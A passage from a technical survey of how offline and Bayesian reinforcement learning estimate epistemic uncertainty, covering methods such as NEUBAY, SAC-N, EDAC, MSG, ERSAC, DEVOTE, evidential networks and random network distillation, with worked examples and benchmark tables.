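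Ma and Lee proved that the number of steps on which EUBRL's policy is more than ε worse than the best policy is at most about SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) for small ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. However, the guarantee doesn't help when only a few trials are available, because the expression equals two million steps even with ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

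The experiments used far fewer. In 1,000 steps on Chain, a noisy five-state problem, EUBRL earned 3,473 on average, compared with 3,158 for posterior sampling and 3,078 for solving the average environment with no bonus. An older Bayesian method with a variance bonus earned 3,465, which is within the margin of error. On Loop, a deterministic nine-state problem, EUBRL earned 395, compared with 377 for posterior sampling and 233 for solving the average environment. EUBRL's lead over the other methods generally grew with problem size, but all the tests used problems small enough for exact updates by counting.

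### NEUBAY: a Bayesian agent without a penalty

Robots with continuous states need an approximate posterior. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", which neither penalises nor rewards uncertainty.

They began with a problem much like that of the two drugs. A dataset held 1,000 pulls of one arm of a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, and none of the other. The recorded arm paid out half the time. The members of an ensemble trained on these data disagreed about ten times as much over the unseen arm as over the recorded one. An agent with a large enough penalty on disagreement always pulled the recorded arm. The Bayesian agent, which had a memory and no penalty, tried the unseen arm briefly in each test of 100 pulls and then settled on whichever arm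 seemed better. It earned slightly less than the penalised agent when the unseen arm was worse, and much more when it was better.

NEUBAY extends this approach to control tasks:

1. It trains 100 neural networks on the dataset to predict rewards and next states. Each network counts as one possible environment, with a probability of 1/100.
2. It picks a recorded history and one of the networks, and simulates what follows. The network stays the same throughout the simulation, as the epistemic POMDP requires.
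3. The simulation, or *rollout*, stops when the 100 networks disagree about the current state and action more than they do anywhere in the dataset. It also stops when the episode ends.
4. A policy and a Q-function, both with memory of the whole episode, learn from a mixture of recorded and simulated steps.

Earlier methods mostly limited rollouts to between 1 and 20 steps because prediction errors build up. Ni and colleagues argue that short rollouts are dangerous once the penalty is gone. A target based on H simulated steps is

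r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H Q

where the last term is the learner's own estimate at the point where the simulation stops. That estimate is the part most prone to overestimation. With γ = 0.99, an error in it keeps 95% of its size after 5 steps, 13% after 200 and less than 1% after 500. The supporting bound concerns values inside the simulated environment, however, so it says nothing about errors in the simulation itself. To limit those, NEUBAY rescales the internal features of each network at every step, which caps how far one prediction can move the state. Without this rescaling, predicted states on one HalfCheetah dataset diverged after about ten steps.

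The tests covered 33 datasets. NeoRL resembles the D4RL locomotion tasks but has data from less varied policies. Adroit uses a simulated robot hand. AntMaze uses a simulated four-legged robot that earns a reward only when it reaches a goal in a maze.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
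| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

The table compares NEUBAY only with pessimistic methods that learn a model of the environment. For Adroit and AntMaze, Ni and colleagues report only the best such method. NEUBAY's average scores were all lower than the best competing method's, slightly on D4RL locomotion and by a wide margin on AntMaze. It had the highest mean score on 7 individual datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant.

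The pattern across datasets partly supports the lesson of the bandit. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour and 5 of 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderate data coverage, but only 3 of 15 with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage. However, Ni and colleagues acknowledge that five of the six AntMaze datasets, which they put in the narrow group, could also count as low-quality, which would weaken the pattern.

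Results also varied a lot between training runs. On hopper-random, recorded from a one-legged robot acting at random, the mean was 24.5 and the standard deviation 28.5. Like its rivals, NEUBAY was tuned online, with settings chosen for each dataset by running policies in the true simulator, which a hospital could not do. Ni and colleagues suggest using the learned posterior for tuning instead, an idea close to SOReL, which a later section covers.

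### Which parts of NEUBAY matter

Ni and colleagues then changed one part at a time. The Adroit and AntMaze averages below cover only the datasets with non-zero scores (three for Adroit and four for AntMaze).

| Version | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 20 networks | 71.6 | 60.3 | 30.0 | 33.2 |
| 5 networks | 65.9 | 59.8 | 32.6 | 28.8 |
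| Cut-off at 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| Cut-off at 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| Cut-off at 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |
| Penalty of 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| Penalty of 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| Penalty of 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| Penalty of 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
| No memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |

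The cut-off had the largest effect outside AntMaze. The standard version stops rollouts at the highest disagreement in the dataset, and a quarter of them typically ran for more than 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Stopping at the 90th percentile made the learner rely on its own value estimates sooner, and scores fell to 5 or below on 16 datasets while the estimated values rose sharply. This happened even though the lower cut-off seems more cautious, since it relies less on the networks.

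Removing NEUBAY's memory lowered its locomotion score by 4.3 points on D4RL and raised it by 2.1 on NeoRL, although memory was essential on AntMaze. The small effect on locomotion is surprising because history-dependence is the main theoretical reason for the Bayesian approach. A policy probably has little to learn during an episode of these locomotion tasks, so NEUBAY's scores on them are better evidence that long rollouts help than that the policy adapts after deployment.

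The penalty subtracted from each simulated reward is proportional to how much the networks disagree, and the table gives its size at their average disagreement in the dataset. Small penalties made almost no difference on average on D4RL locomotion, but penalties had large effects on some individual datasets. With a suitable penalty, scores rose from 54.2 to 105.8 on hopper-medium, from 24.5 to 48.2 on hopper-random, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on pen-human, a dataset of human demonstrations of handling a pen. Each needed a different penalty, and heavy penalties clearly lowered scores on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets. The comparison somewhat favours the version without a penalty, because all the other settings were tuned for it.

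### The worst plausible environment or the average one

Behind these experiments is a disagreement over what an offline learner should maximise. Let J(π, m) be the expected return of policy π in environment m. A pessimist chooses the policy with the best return in the worst plausible environment, and a Bayesian chooses the one with the best average return over the posterior:

worst case: max_π min_m J(π, m)  average case: max_π E[J(π, m)]

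For the doctor with 100 patients, the worst plausible environment is one in which the untried drug never works. Testing it on ten patients would then yield 45 recoveries on average, compared with 50 if everyone gets the familiar drug, so a doctor following the worst-case rule never runs the test. If the untried drug always works, testing it leads to 100 recoveries, but this doctor still gets an average of 50 because the potential benefit, however large, doesn't affect the choice.

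Ni and colleagues show that some common pessimistic methods take this to an extreme. Allowing only recorded actions in the temporal-difference target amounts to assuming that any other action leads to the lowest possible reward forever. They also prove that for some problems and datasets, the average-case policy beats the worst-case one by a definite margin. This can happen because, under their measure of data coverage, a single environment that the data cannot rule out may make worst-case coverage infinitely bad but has little effect on the average if its probability is low. The theorem does not establish how common such cases are, and it requires the posterior to give the true environment nonzero probability.

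The argument for optimizing the worst case is that a policy's user faces only one environment, and the policy may perform badly there even if its average over possible environments is good. The guarantees for pessimism in the previous section also hold without any prior. A Bayesian could reply that someone still has to choose which environments count as plausible. If the set includes everything the data permit, the worst-case rule can never try anything new, and choosing a smaller set requires judging which possibilities to ignore.

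PhyB (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026, *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*) gives an estimate between the worst case and the plain average. It draws ten learned models from a larger pool. For each state and action, it keeps the five models that predict the lowest future value and averages those values with weights proportional to exp(−q/λ), where q is a model's value. If the ten values are 1, 2, …, 10, the worst case is 1 and the plain average is 5.5. PhyB gives 1.55 with λ = 1, and approaches 3 as λ grows.

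The weights depend on how bad an outcome each model predicts, not on how well the model fits the data, so they are more a deliberate bias towards pessimism than a posterior in the usual sense. Lin and colleagues answer that the values themselves depend on the data. PhyB also reselects its models at every step and has no memory, so it cannot learn which environment it is in.

On 18 D4RL locomotion datasets, PhyB averaged a score of 91.0, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, an earlier method that concentrates on one level of pessimism. On the 12 datasets reported in both the PhyB and NEUBAY papers, PhyB averaged 81.7 and NEUBAY 80.1, even though PhyB used the same settings for every dataset. PhyB's higher average is entirely due to hopper-medium, because on the other eleven datasets NEUBAY averaged 82.5 and PhyB 79.2.

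Lin and colleagues recommend more pessimism for low-quality datasets, whereas Ni and colleagues find that pessimism does the most harm on them. The evidence from PhyB is thin. Lowering λ to make PhyB more pessimistic improved its performance by 3% on one of the three random datasets, made no difference on another and reduced performance by 5% on the third. On three datasets that mix medium and expert behaviour, PhyB did best when it kept all of its models instead of discarding the optimistic ones.

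### Exploring after deployment

The average-case objective makes the most sense if the policy can learn from its mistakes. In their position paper, Ni and colleagues argue that offline training should therefore produce an *adaptive policy prior*, a policy that remembers what has happened, still tries uncertain actions, and switches to others when they fail. It may adapt through memory alone, planning, or further training. They accept that moderate pessimism may still be necessary.

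One objection is that offline training need only provide a stable start, because later online training can supply the adaptation. Ni and colleagues agree when new trials are plentiful, but not when there are too few to recover actions that heavy pessimism has nearly ruled out. Testing this claim requires benchmarks that add up returns over several episodes in a range of environments, including some that have changed since data collection, and few existing benchmarks do this.

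How well an adaptive policy explores depends on its prior. Ma and Lee constructed a two-armed bandit with a confidently wrong prior, in which EUBRL is likely to keep choosing the worse arm indefinitely. NEUBAY's prior is harder to inspect. When the data contain nothing about an arm, the 100 networks' predictions for it reflect their design and random starting weights. If all 100 predicted a lower reward for the unseen arm than for the familiar one, the agent would have no reason to try it.

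An overly optimistic prior is more dangerous when mistakes are permanent. Suppose the data contain no fast steps, and the machine can only keep working or break. With a uniform prior on the chance of breakage, the best plan that starts with a fast step is worth 6.5, compared with 10 for always running slowly, so a Bayes-adaptive learner always runs slowly. If the prior is instead equivalent to having seen 20 fast steps, one of which broke the machine, a single fast step followed by slow running appears to be worth 10.55. The learner takes the fast step, lowers its estimate of the breakage rate each time the machine survives, and keeps running fast until the machine breaks. At the true breakage rate of 0.2, this policy is worth about 7.1, and the breakage that would correct the estimate also ends the episode. For safety-critical uses, Ni and colleagues suggest putting the uncertainty penalty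 back into NEUBAY.

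## Ensembles of value functions

NEUBAY's networks predict rewards and next states, so the learner has to simulate many steps to find out how much their disagreement affects the return. In an ensemble of Q-functions, each member estimates the return directly. The estimate for an action looks fairly reliable if ten Q-functions trained on the same records value it between 9 and 11, but not if their values range from 2 to 25.

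### Where the disagreement comes from

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) used an ensemble of value functions for exploration. The ensemble is a single network with several outputs, called heads, each of which estimates the Q-function separately. According to *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018), the heads start from different random weights, and each computes its temporal-difference targets from an older copy of itself. A random mask on each transition also determines which heads learn from it, which is a form of bootstrap resampling.

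At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and acts on its value estimates until the episode ends, much as posterior sampling uses one sampled environment. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) explains that uncertainty about an action makes its sampled values vary, so some samples favour trying it. Osband and colleagues report faster learning on most Atari games. Changing the share of transitions used to train each head apparently made no difference, which suggests that much of the useful disagreement between heads came from their random starting weights.

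Ensemble members with different starting weights can agree on recorded actions but disagree on untried ones. Let Q = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that every record has features (1, 0) and a return of 10. Training moves w₁ to 10 in every member but never changes w₂, because x₂ is always zero. Three members whose w₂ started at −1, 0.5 and 2 all predict 10 for the recorded action, but they predict 9, 10.5 and 12 for an untried action with features (1, 1). In neural networks, training on recorded actions also changes the predictions for other actions, and can bring members into agreement where there are no data.

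In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer therefore make the initial disagreement permanent. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a random network that never changes:

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + gₖ(s, a)

To fit the data, fₖ has to cancel gₖ at the recorded actions. It does not have to do so at other actions, so the members keep much of the variation in their priors there. Many networks are trained with a penalty on large weights, which gradually erases the starting weights but does not change gₖ. The paper does not settle which prior functions suit deep reinforcement learning.

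### Taking the lowest of many estimates

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, turned soft actor-critic into an offline algorithm mainly by changing one number. The usual version trains two Q-functions and trusts the lower one. Their version, SAC-N, trains N of them. For each recorded transition, it draws a next action a′ from the current policy and trains every member towards the same target:

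y = r + γ[minⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′) − β log π(a′ | s′)]

The logarithm term is soft actor-critic's standard bonus for keeping the policy random. SAC-N also adjusts the policy to raise the minimum plus this bonus at the recorded states.

The minimum acts as a lower confidence bound. Suppose the N estimates for an action are independent and normally distributed, with mean m and standard deviation σ. The lowest is above m − xσ only if all of them are, which has probability Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance that one normal error is below x standard deviations. With ten members, the minimum has a median 1.50 standard deviations below m and a mean 1.54 below. In the optimizer's curse, the highest estimate among ten equally good actions was too high by the same 1.54 standard deviations on average, so SAC-N in effect applies the same bias in the opposite direction.

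Adding members makes the ensemble's minimum more pessimistic, but with diminishing effect. On average, the minimum is 0.56 standard deviations below the mean with two members, 2.25 with 50 and 3.04 with 500.

An and colleagues measured the gap between the mean and the minimum value estimates of a ten-member ensemble on HalfCheetah's medium dataset. Throughout training, the gap was much larger for random actions than for the behaviour policy's actions, as a useful penalty requires. SAC-N averaged 84.5 over 18 D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own runs of CQL and 49.9 for copying the recorded actions. Five or fewer networks were enough on datasets that covered a policy's whole training history, which includes a wide range of behaviour. Other datasets for the one-legged hopper needed 200 to 500 networks.

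An and colleagues traced this need to the slopes of the Q-functions. Training makes the members nearly agree at a recorded action a. At a distance k from it, in direction w, member j predicts about Q(a) + k⟨w, ∇Qⱼ⟩, where ∇Qⱼ is the slope of its Q-function with respect to the action. The variance across members is then

k² wᵀ Var(∇Qⱼ) w

If all the slopes point the same way, every member predicts the same improvement in that direction. The minimum is then hardly lower than the mean, and the policy moves away from the data without a penalty. With hundreds of members, a few are likely to have a different slope.

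Their second algorithm, EDAC, produces this variety directly by adding a term to the training loss:

(η/(N − 1)) Σ cos(∇Qᵢ, ∇Qⱼ)

The sum runs over all pairs of different members at recorded actions, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The cosine is 1 for slopes in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, so training pushes the slopes apart. EDAC averaged 85.2 on the same datasets and needed fewer than 50 networks on the hopper tasks. It took 31 seconds to run a thousand training steps, while SAC-N with 500 networks took 44.

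EDAC's advantage over SAC-N was largest on pen-human, a dataset of only 5,000 steps. EDAC scored 52.1 and SAC-N 9.5, while copying the actions in the data scored 25.8. Both algorithms scored below 1 on the human data for hammering a nail and for moving a ball.

EDAC's term does not guarantee a penalty in every direction. If half the slopes point left and half point right, their total variance is as large as it can be, but the members still agree about the effect of moving up or down. An and colleagues would ideally have maximised the variance in the direction where the slopes vary least, but they used the total because it takes much less computation, and they argue that the two goals are closely related. The term also spreads the members apart whether or not the values of nearby actions are uncertain given the data, so the size of the disagreement depends partly on η.

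### Shared and independent targets

SAC-N and EDAC train all their members towards one number. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, show that this common practice can distort the uncertainty. If the members disagree about the value of the next state, their values for the present action should differ too. A shared target prevents this, because every member learns the same, lower number. The alternative is to give each member its own target:

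shared: y = r + γ[mean Q(s′, a′) − sd Q(s′, a′)]

independent: yᵢ = r + γQᵢ(s′, a′)

Here "sd" is the standard deviation across members. With independent targets, each member is trained on targets computed from its own value estimates, and the learner subtracts the standard deviation only when it chooses an action.

Ghasemipour and colleagues derived the penalties for independent and shared targets, assuming infinitely wide networks that evaluate a fixed policy. The penalty is the standard deviation of a weighted sum of errors when targets are independent, and a weighted sum of standard deviations when they are shared. The weights depend on how the network generalises from the recorded actions to those the policy would take next.

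Suppose two independent errors have standard deviations of 1 and 3 and weights of 1 and 0.5. Independent targets give a penalty of √(1 + 2.25), or about 1.8, and shared targets give 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The shared penalty is too large because it does not account for errors cancelling, the same problem that O'Donoghue and colleagues criticised in step-by-step bonuses.

The second weight can also be negative, because models extrapolate. For example, if a straight line passes through the values at 1 and 2, its prediction at 3 is twice the second value minus the first, so lowering the first value raises the prediction. With weights of 1 and −0.5, independent targets still give a penalty of 1.8, but shared targets give 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which raises the estimate. This cannot happen with independent targets, because a standard deviation is never negative.

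The shared penalty can also become a bonus outside the theory of infinite networks. In simulations that fitted linear models with 60 features to random datasets of 25 transitions, this happened for at least one action in 221 of 1,000 runs.

The MSG algorithm trains separate networks with independent targets and adjusts the policy to raise the mean of their value estimates minus a multiple of the standard deviation. It can also include a term like CQL's. The table gives scores on four of the AntMaze datasets, where the learner must combine pieces of recorded paths to reach the goal.

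| Maze and dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 74.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

When Ghasemipour and colleagues changed two lines of code to make MSG use shared targets, it failed completely on the medium and large mazes. This is good evidence that independent targets matter there. The comparison with CQL and IQL is less reliable because the researchers chose MSG's settings separately for each dataset.

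The locomotion results are harder to interpret. With four networks, a shared minimum did as well as MSG. With 64, it did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's scores stayed the same. Yet SAC-N also uses a shared minimum, and on the hopper it did best with hundreds of networks. An and colleagues varied the number of networks by dataset, which may explain part of the difference.

MSG still needed the CQL-like term when the data came only from experts. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that an ensemble cannot predict the results of bad actions if its training data contains none. The term also helped with the hopper and the two-legged walker, where small deviations can make the robot fall.

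Training 64 separate networks took about nine times as long as training one. Ensembles that share most of their weights, as the heads of bootstrapped DQN do, were much faster but failed on AntMaze with most settings. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer way of sharing weights. The next section covers, more generally, substitutes that need less compute.

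### Keeping the correlation between actions

Taking the minimum separately for each action discards information about how the errors are related across actions. Suppose one member values two actions at 10 and 4, and another values them at 4 and 10. SAC-N gives both actions a value of 4, so it also gives 4 to a policy that chooses between them with equal probability, even though both members' estimates for that policy are 7.

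Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat the problem as a choice of *uncertainty set*, the set of value combinations that the learner considers possible. They prove that SAC-N corresponds to a box, which allows every action to have its lowest value at the same time. Their algorithm, ERSAC, allows other shapes. One is the *convex hull*, which contains only the members' own combinations of values and averages of them. Another is an ellipsoid fitted to the members, for which the worst value of a policy is

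Σₐ π(a) μ(a) − ρ√(πᵀ Σ π)

where μ(a) is the mean value of action a, the Σ under the root is the covariance matrix of the action values, and ρ is the ellipsoid's radius. In the example, the errors cancel, the root is zero, and the random policy is worth 7. For a policy that always takes the same action, the hull gives the same value as the box, so the correlation only matters while the policy is mixing actions.

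The differences were largest with little data. The next table shows normalised returns for ensembles, averaged over datasets from cautious, neutral and risk-seeking behaviour policies. RiverSwim is a small problem in which the agent must swim against a current, and LunarLander is a simulated spacecraft landing. The ellipsoid covers 90% of the ensemble members.

| Task and data | Box (SAC-N) | Hull | Ellipsoid |
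|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 10 records per state | 47 | 58 | 60 |
| RiverSwim, 1,000 records per state | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 records | 69 | 74 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 records | 98 | 100 | 104 |

Correlation cannot fully explain these gains, because the hull also preserves it but gained only 5 points on the small LunarLander dataset, compared with 28 for the ellipsoid. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, every method trained on 1,000 records scored between 74 and 79, below the 90 scored by the policies that produced the data.

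Chenreddy and Delage also replace the ensemble with an *epistemic neural network*, a design that Osband and co-authors introduced in 2023. The network takes a random input z along with the state and action, and each value of z yields one plausible Q-function. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which z is the index of an ensemble member. In the version used here, called an epinet, a main network predicts the mean, and a small added part that depends on z combines a trainable network with a fixed random prior. During training, each record's target shifts by a small random amount that varies with z, which serves a similar purpose to the masks in bootstrapped DQN.

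If the added part is linear in z, the mean and covariance can be computed from the network's outputs without sampling. On LunarLander, this version scored about the same as the ellipsoid from an ensemble and took 0.10 seconds per pass instead of 0.56. All versions of ERSAC require discrete actions. They also train every sample towards a shared target, which makes them vulnerable to the problem that Ghasemipour and colleagues identified.

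### When the prior leaks into the targets

A fixed random prior can cause trouble of its own when a network learns from temporal-difference targets. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, show this by writing Q as f + g in the training loss. The trainable part f then learns as if the reward were

r + γg(s′, a′, z) − g(s, a, z)

Suppose r = 1 and γ = 0.9. If g is −1 at the present action and 2 at the next, the apparent reward is 3.8. For another z, where g is 1 and then −1, it is −0.9. The false parts of these rewards, which come from g, have a discounted sum of −g(s, a, z) over the whole future, so they would do no harm if f could fit them perfectly. In practice, the network fits them imperfectly, and the errors pass from target to target along with the errors about real rewards.

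Their algorithm, DEVOTE, separates the two signals:

1. A base network b(s, a) learns ordinary Q-values from the rewards and never sees the prior.
2. A corrector c(s, a, z) learns to equal −g(s, a, z) at the recorded actions. What remains, g + c, should be near zero there and larger elsewhere.
3. A third network learns the discounted sum of the remainders at later steps, which carries the uncertainty back to earlier states.

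To test this separation, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a partly trained policy for a simulated cart and pole and trained only the Q-functions. They compared the predicted uncertainty at rarely and commonly visited states, and checked the values against the returns from simulated runs. Separate training was better than ordinary temporal-difference training at detecting rarely visited states and at giving higher uncertainty where the error was larger. This held for all the priors they tried on the cart and pole, but only for smoother priors on a running robot. Ordinary training gave almost the same uncertainty everywhere.

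They also examined which prior to use. The usual random networks were almost linear over the range of the data, so cancelling them at a few points also cancelled them between those points. A prior made of random cosine waves varies more, so uncertainty remains between the points. On eight ordinary prediction datasets, the two measures of quality gave opposite results. The first, AUROC, is the chance that a badly predicted unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

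| Method | AUROC | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with bootstrap resampling | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Random-network prior | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Cosine prior | 0.844 | 0.176 |

The cosine prior was best at recognising unfamiliar inputs, but the plain ensemble was best at ranking the sizes of errors. DEVOTE's corrector may contribute to this because it learns from states and actions alone. It can cancel the prior after a handful of records, however much their rewards vary, so DEVOTE may assign similar uncertainty to a gamble played five times and one played 5,000 times.

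DEVOTE is an exploration algorithm, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues did not test its uncertainty estimates as an offline penalty. They chose the smoothness of the prior for each task based on how well the agent explored, which is impossible with a fixed dataset.

### What the disagreement measures

All these methods treat disagreement as a measure of ignorance. Young proved that it can fail as one in two different ways.

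The first result is that ensemble members can come to agree while epistemic uncertainty remains, when the networks train on many datasets drawn from a prior and learn to predict from whichever dataset they receive. In the earlier example, a new drug works for either 90% or 10% of patients, and the records do not show which. The best prediction is 50%, and with enough training every member converges to it, whereas members drawn from the posterior would split evenly between 90% and 10%. In Young's experiment, the disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368.

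None of the offline algorithms above trains this way, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But shared targets carry a related risk. Chenreddy and Delage note that ERSAC's loss permits a solution in which every sampled Q-function equals the average target, which shrinks the uncertainty set to a point. They recommend stopping early or using a prior to prevent this.

Young's second result is closer to ordinary ensembles. It covers linear models that have more weights than records and fit noiseless data exactly by gradient descent. The variance of the members' predictions for an action with features x is

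α² ‖P x‖²

where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights, and P x is the part of x that points in directions absent from the data. In the two-weight example, P x is (0, 1) for the untried action, so the variance is α². If the designer doubles the starting weights, the apparent uncertainty quadruples in variance, even though the data are the same.

This theorem does not cover neural networks with temporal-difference targets, and Young reports no reinforcement learning experiments. But in the formula that Ghasemipour and colleagues derived for very wide networks, the rewards likewise affect only the mean, while the penalty depends on the members' initial outputs and on how the network generalises. Doubling the initial outputs would therefore double MSG's penalty. This may be one reason why MSG worked best when it subtracted four or eight standard deviations. If the standard deviations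 were accurate and the errors normally distributed, an overestimate of at least four standard deviations would occur in only about one in 30,000 estimates.

The pattern of disagreement among ensemble members can be useful even when its scale is arbitrary. In Young's formula, the variance is zero for actions that the data determine and grows with distance from those actions, so a learner can use it once someone has tuned the multiplier. With noisy rewards, zero variance would understate the uncertainty, because a single record would remove all disagreement in its direction. Masks and randomly shifted targets counteract this by giving the members different versions of the data.

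The scale has a correct value only relative to a prior. In the linear case, if the true weights come from a normal prior with standard deviation τ, the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct value, so it is correct when α equals τ. A fixed random prior makes this scale a deliberate choice, but the dataset may not help in choosing it. In the two-weight example, the records fit equally well for any value of w₂, so they can't be used to determine how widely the members should disagree about it.

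## Uncertainty from a single network

Larger ensembles need more computation. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) reports that a million training steps of SAC-N took 13 minutes with two Q-functions, 97 with 100 and 424 with 500, the size that some hopper datasets required. Those networks were small, and Nikulin and colleagues consider even ten Q-functions too computationally demanding when each has 80 million weights. Ensembles that share most of their weights need less computation but did badly on AntMaze, so several groups have tried to estimate uncertainty with a single network.

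### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which helps to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout continues to switch units off after training. Charpentier and colleagues apply it to a Q-network that outputs a mean and a spread:

1. Run the network K times on the same state and action, with a different random set of units off each time.
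2. Average the K means to estimate the value.
3. Average the K spreads to estimate the uncertainty due to chance.
4. Take the variance of the K means as the uncertainty due to ignorance.

Gal and Ghahramani proposed the method in 2016 and interpreted the K versions of the network as samples from an approximate posterior. The method requires training only one network, but each estimate takes K passes through it.

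The variance in step 4 need not shrink as data accumulate. Suppose ten units each contribute 1 to a predicted value of 10. Dropout switches each off with probability 0.1 and scales up the rest to keep the average at 10. The prediction then has a standard deviation of 1.05. With 1,000 units contributing 0.01 each, the standard deviation would be 0.11. The number of records affects this result only if training happens to spread the prediction over more units. Charpentier and colleagues cite a proof that dropout's uncertainty does not concentrate with more data, and add that it is not guaranteed to be high for extreme, unfamiliar states.

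### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a distribution over possible predictions in a single pass. The algorithm by Stutts and colleagues, which an earlier section compared with UA-DQN, uses a version for numerical outcomes. For each quantity that it predicts, the network outputs a mean and three positive numbers, ν, α and β, which give two variances:

chance: β/(α − 1)  ignorance: β/(ν(α − 1))

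The number ν acts as a count of imaginary observations. Training raises the probability that the network assigns to the recorded outcomes. For a given mean and α, however, this probability depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν, so very different pairs fit equally well. With α = 2:

| β | ν | Variance due to chance | Variance due to ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.6 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
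| 1.98 | 99 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

The data can determine the total of 2 but not how to split it. An extra penalty on confident errors determines the split, and the designer chooses the strength of that penalty.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this kind of training, which averages the possible predictions and then scores the average, from training that scores each possible prediction and then averages the scores. The second kind is common for predicting categories and has a different fault. The network gets the best score by putting all the probability on one success rate, however few the records, so designers add a penalty that pulls the distribution back towards a prior.

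Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that several popular evidential deep learning methods train the network to output a distribution that does not depend on the sample size. With a uniform prior and a penalty of strength λ, this distribution is the posterior after 1/λ trials, regardless of how many trials were actually observed. If λ = 0.1, an action with 2 successes in 4 trials and one with 200 in 400 both get a standard deviation of 0.14 for the success rate. The correct values are 0.19 and 0.025.

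A better loss function may not exist. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that the proposed losses do not reward faithful estimates of epistemic uncertainty. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) extends the criticism to losses of this type in general. This is probably because training compares a distribution over success rates with single successes and failures, never with a success rate. The paper concludes that learning epistemic uncertainty requires a prior.

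An evidential network can still rank inputs usefully. Jürgens and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires giving them higher uncertainty values than familiar ones. Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks are really doing this kind of detection. They obtained more faithful estimates by training several models with bootstrap resampling and then training one evidential network to imitate them, but this brings back much of the extra training that a single network avoids. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) describes evidential learning as unsuitable for proper epistemic uncertainty and reports a lack of principled tools for checking such estimates.

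Exploration also depends largely on ranking, which may be why Stutts and colleagues got good results. Their method's best episode scored 199 in Seaquest, compared with 95 for UA-DQN, and 65 in Freeway, compared with 69. They turned off a setting that makes the game randomly repeat actions, so the test had less randomness than usual. A later section covers SEVI, an evidential method for robots.

### Random network distillation

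*Random network distillation* (RND), which Burda and co-authors introduced in 2018 for exploration, measures how unfamiliar an input is. It trains a network u on the recorded data, without using rewards, to match the outputs of a network g whose random weights stay fixed. The uncertainty estimate is the squared error (u − g)², which should be near zero for inputs like the recorded ones and larger elsewhere.

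The two-weight model from the previous section shows the link with ensembles. Every record has features (1, 0), so training matches u's first weight exactly to g's and leaves u's second weight unchanged. If the second weights are 2 in u and −1 in g, the squared error for an untried action with features (1, 1) is 9. Averaged over random starting weights with variance α², the squared error is 2α². Half of this average is α², which is exactly the variance of an ensemble trained on the same records.

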